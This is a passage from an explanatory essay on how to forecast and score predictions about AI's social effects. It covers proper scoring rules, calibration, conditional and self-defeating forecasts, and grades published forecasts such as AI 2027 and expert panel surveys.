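A forecaster can fill some of these gaps by combining tools. For the courts, they could take the speed of automation from GATE or a simple trend and the chance of each policy from a conditional tree, then use both in the queue calculation to estimate the delay. None of these tools will reveal a reaction that nobody thought to include, so it helps to show the draft forecast to people who would have to react, such as court clerks and defence lawyers.

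### When a plain list is enough

Most effects don't need all eight steps. A list of first-order consequences works over a short horizon, before people have had time to react. The self-represented share of federal cases was 11.6 per cent in the court year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 11.4 per cent in the year after. A forecaster who assumed no reaction would have been right for 2023 but badly wrong for 2025.

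A list of first-order effects also works when people have little reason to react. In social security benefit appeals, for example, lawyers and other representatives charge capped fees and already handle most claims. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in these cases was lower in 2025 than before AI, so a court that hears mainly such appeals could have ignored AI drafting. Even a strong reaction may not matter if the direct effect is small. If AI saves a court clerk ten minutes a week, a forecast doesn't need to model how the clerk uses that time.

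A forecaster can test this quickly by guessing the largest plausible reaction and asking whether it would change anyone's decision. In the court example, 120,000 self-represented cases a year would add about a year to the wait. That is enough to make Congress consider adding judges, but it wouldn't change how much paper a clerk orders for next month.

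## How can forecasts of AI's social effects be scored?

A forecast can be scored only if people who disagree about it can check who was right on a date they agreed in advance. Few entries in a consequence list allow this. Nesnow expected the number of taxi and truck drivers to fall "eventually to zero", but "eventually" sets no date, so the number of drivers in any given year can't refute him. He also expected car insurance in its present form to disappear, which leaves open how much it would have to change. Neither entry has a probability, so readers can't tell whether he was nearly certain or guessing.

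Many entries also overlap. Driving licences, motor vehicle departments and driving jobs would all disappear for the same reason, so if all three predictions came true, Nesnow would deserve credit for little more than one. He also is not penalised for effects he left out, such as cars driving home empty. An organiser can fix this by writing the questions first and giving every forecaster the same set. Any question a forecaster leaves blank then counts as a forecast of 50 per cent, or whatever probability past cases suggest.

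### Scoring probabilities and quantities

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. If a writer gives ten items 90 per cent each and five of them happen, the average score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) ÷ 10, or 0.41. Someone who claimed no knowledge and gave every item 50 per cent would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

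The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 90 per cent. A contest that rewards only the winner can remove this incentive to be truthful, because exaggerating may improve a forecaster's chance of coming first.

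The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A 2022 tournament included subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores are similar, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.77 and 2.45. A forecast of zero would have scored infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore useful for rare but serious events, though one careless answer can ruin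 an average.

For quantities, forecasters can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For each possible value *x*, it takes the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less, and works out the Brier score of that probability. Adding these scores up over all values gives

CRPS = ∫ (F(*x*) − H(*x*))² d*x*,

where F(*x*) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than *x*, and H(*x*) is 0 below the actual result and 1 from there upwards. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance that new court cases will wait an extra 2 months, 50 per cent to 6 months and 25 per cent to 12 months. If the extra wait turns out to be 8 months, the score is 4 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75² + 4 × 0.25², or about 1.6 months. A forecaster who had simply said 6 months would score 2, the size of the error. But if the wait had been exactly 6 months, the single number would have scored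 0 and the range about 0.6.

A score also needs a baseline, because some questions are easy. When the institute did its analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster of AI's social effects should have to beat the same two rules.

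Scorers can also check *calibration*, which means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. Forecasts that are well calibrated on elections or sport may therefore not be well calibrated on AI.

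### Outcomes and effects

We can score a forecast of the number of American radiologists by counting them, but to score a forecast of how AI will change that number, we would also need to know how many there would have been without AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, contains forecasts of economic outcomes and of AI's contribution to them. The median respondent in each of five groups, from economists to the general public, expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent by 2030. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run. The extra half a percentage point may not all reflect the expected effect of AI, because respondents could also disagree with those forecasters about immigration or taxes. The paper also includes a forecast that, if AI progresses rapidly, labour force participation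 will fall by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs. In 2050 anyone will be able to look up the total decline, but economists will have to estimate AI's share.

They can estimate such a share when people adopt a technology at different times. Suppose some courts let judges use AI in 2027 and others don't until 2029. Between 2026 and 2028, the average wait falls from 10 months to 8 in the courts that use AI and from 10 to 9.5 in the others. If waits would have changed equally in both groups without AI, then AI cut them by 1.5 months, and a forecaster who predicted a cut of 2 months was off by half a month.

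This comparison misses any reaction that affects both groups. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper everywhere, courts without AI also receive more cases, and the comparison leaves out the extra delay. The comparison can also overstate AI's effect. A firm that adopts AI may take customers from one that doesn't, so comparing their staff numbers can suggest that AI created jobs when it only moved them. Researchers can reduce both errors by comparing whole regions or industries, though they then have fewer cases.

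In a *natural experiment*, something unrelated to the outcome determines who gets the technology, as when nineteenth-century expedition routes influenced where America built its motorways. Researchers can sometimes assign the technology at random instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers on open-source projects took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The tools and the work were different, so both results could be right. But a forecast of AI's effect on productivity could pass or fail depending on which kind of evidence is used, so graders should choose the kind before the results arrive.

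When no comparison group exists, forecasters can at least publish in advance what they expect to happen without the technology. This baseline may be wrong, but nobody can adjust it later to suit the result, for instance by picking a convenient starting year for lawyers' caseloads.

### When the condition never occurs

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs. In the earlier conditional tree, the chance of long court delays was 20 per cent if judges are allowed to use AI by 2028, and 63 per cent if they are not. If they are not allowed to by then, graders can score only the 63 per cent forecast and should cancel the other, counting it as neither right nor wrong. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets likewise have to refund bets when the condition is not met.

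Cancelling a conditional forecast when its condition doesn't occur is fair, but it lets people be careless about conditions they consider unlikely. An organiser can discourage this by asking many conditional questions, so that some unlikely conditions occur. Forecasters should also give a probability for the condition itself, which graders can always score.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy has. Courts might let judges use AI because delays are already bad, so waits would be long under that policy even if it shortened them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses the same problem with mask mandates. Governments tend to impose them during bad outbreaks, so mandates can be associated with more deaths even if masks save lives.

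One remedy is to add the other causes to the condition, for instance by asking what delays will be if judges may use AI and the backlog in 2027 was large. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to forecast. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could handle that many, since they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions, and no study has tested questions that combine many conditions. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test conditional forecasting, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

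### Direction, size, timing and omission

Scoring a forecast simply as right or wrong loses useful information. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and by 2026 had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It counts predictions that were too early as misses, so readers can't tell from the totals how many misses were early and how many will never come true. One partial hit was a forecast of a backlash against data centres. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the forecast had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

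Four separate grades would distinguish these errors. *Direction* shows whether the quantity moved the way the forecaster expected. *Size* measures how far the forecast amount was from the actual one, and *timing* measures how much earlier or later the change came than forecast. *Omission* shows whether the forecaster left out something large enough to change the answer. Before the result is known, a separate panel should list the reactions it considers important, to limit hindsight bias.

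Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is a useful test because it reads like an entry in a consequence list but has a deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) files it under "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it missed. By comparison, the 1993 government projection about telecommuting came from a model that allowed for other drivers filling the road space telecommuters freed.

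| Grade | Hinton: hospitals can stop training radiologists, as AI will do better within 5 to 10 years | 1993 projection: telecommuting will cut vehicle miles by 0.7 to 1.4% within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Wrong for jobs, as the number of radiologists rose | Probably right |
| Size | No figure given | About right by 2019, probably too high for 2003 |
| Timing | Both deadlines have passed without a fall in jobs | Probably several years early |
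| Omission | Growth in scans, radiologists' other duties, and payment rules | Allowed for the main reaction |

The grades for the telecommuting projection come from a rough calculation. Just before the pandemic, people worked at home on about 7 per cent of paid workdays, and commuting made up about a fifth of vehicle miles. Without any home working, vehicle miles would have been roughly 1.5 per cent higher, or 1 per cent if people made some extra trips on their days at home. Home working was rarer in 2003, the projection's deadline, so the reduction then was probably smaller.

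Hinton's grade for direction is based on the number of jobs. Scans would probably have increased anyway, so demand for radiologists may still be lower than it would have been without AI. Both forecasts were also famous or easy to find, so their grades are weak evidence of which method is better in general.

### Questions that take decades

We need to know whose forecasts about 2050 to trust well before 2050. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and suggest watching for events that would make planners rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. An early indicator helps most when rival views disagree about it. If one forecaster gives it an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 20, its arrival multiplies the odds of the first forecaster's view against the second's by four. If both had said 60 per cent, its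 arrival would not help us choose between them.

A forecaster's short-term accuracy is weak evidence of their long-term accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. The test had limited statistical power, because only 38 questions had resolved and the groups of forecasters had similar scores. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected powerful AI soon predicted one year's progress about as well as people who expected it much later.

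Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. If forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, their most sensible answer is their own best estimate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

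Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for agreeing on a wrong answer. Suppose someone in 2022 privately gave AI a 20 per cent chance of a gold medal but knew that superforecasters would say about 2 per cent. The method would have rewarded that person for saying 2, the less accurate answer. The experiment shows that it can work when a group has no large shared bias, but forecasters may well share a large bias about an unprecedented technology. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. An organiser could also ask forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the group's, and keep both until the answer is known.

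When a panel will settle a question by vote, a forecast of the vote can also be mistaken for the probability of the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. It reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

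### Forecasts that change the outcome

Hinton's forecast may have put some doctors off radiology, which would have made radiologists scarcer. A warning can similarly prevent what it predicts. Suppose that the chance of long court delays is 60 per cent without a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point because Congress responds to the warning. A forecaster who publishes 60 per cent reduces the chance to 30 per cent and looks too pessimistic. The forecast that remains true after publication is 40 per cent, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. This is equilibrium reasoning that includes the forecast as one of the causes.

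Proper scoring rules also work imperfectly here. In this example, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 42.5 per cent, although the real chance would then be about 39 per cent. The gap is small, but it would grow if readers reacted more strongly. An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting forecasts privately and publishing them only after the result is known, but then the forecasts can't help anyone prepare.

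Forecasters can also state what response they assume. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't been clear about this and that some of them had made opposite assumptions. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while calling for an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause, graders should void the predicted dates, so the forecast would go unscored in the case where the warning worked. A second forecast that includes the likely political response could still be scored.

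### How published forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives figures for particular months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each figure with what had happened and calculated the pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than the predicted June.

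The overall pace depends on how the graders combine these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before averaging across categories, and got 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress on that prediction look further behind. By August they estimated the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

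The scenario's own writers assigned these grades, though they publish the underlying figures. An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, gives each prediction one of six statuses, such as "Ahead" or "Behind", and lists the evidence for and against. Neither method scores probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. A reader who treats the scenario as a firm prediction of 2027 will therefore grade it too harshly if AGI arrives in 2029.

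*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, which collect probabilities from 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. If that counts as a success, the forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.16, which doesn't reflect that the solution came 14 years before the deadline. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance of it happening that year, which gets a poor score of 0.90. A panel therefore needs to ask about several dates to grade timing.

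According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists had raised their expectations by the following spring. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests that they now think their earlier forecasts were too low, but nobody can score either set until 2040.

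In the same survey, the median expert thought AGI had an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert's date was 2050. That implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

More forecasting questions have resolved about what AI can do than about how it affects society. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts and his own. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a separate survey about 2025. The table combines some results from these two sources with results from the two already described.

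| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32%, from Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours, from the panel | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88%, from the 2025 survey | 81% |
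| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4%, from most panelists | 5.7% |
| Public attention to AI, 2025 | Higher than the result, from the 2025 survey | Lower than forecast |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect, from most forecasters | No large effect |

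Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's abilities, though not on every test. They also underestimated how much people would pay for AI and use it at work, but overestimated how much the public would care about it. *AI 2027*'s biggest error was also in its forecast of public attention. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether their survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than its results suggest.

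The correct forecasts about GDP and employment deserve only modest credit, because anyone who assumed no change would have made them too. They are still evidence against the expectation that rapid gains in AI's abilities would show up in the whole economy within 18 months. None of the results in the table tests whether forecasters can predict a strong reaction, such as a price fall that creates more jobs than it removes.

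Better scores on capability questions may not settle the larger disagreement. In the Chicago working paper, experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. To find out who is right, panels would need to make more forecasts of quantities such as junior hiring, court delays or the pay of displaced workers, both with and without rapid AI progress.
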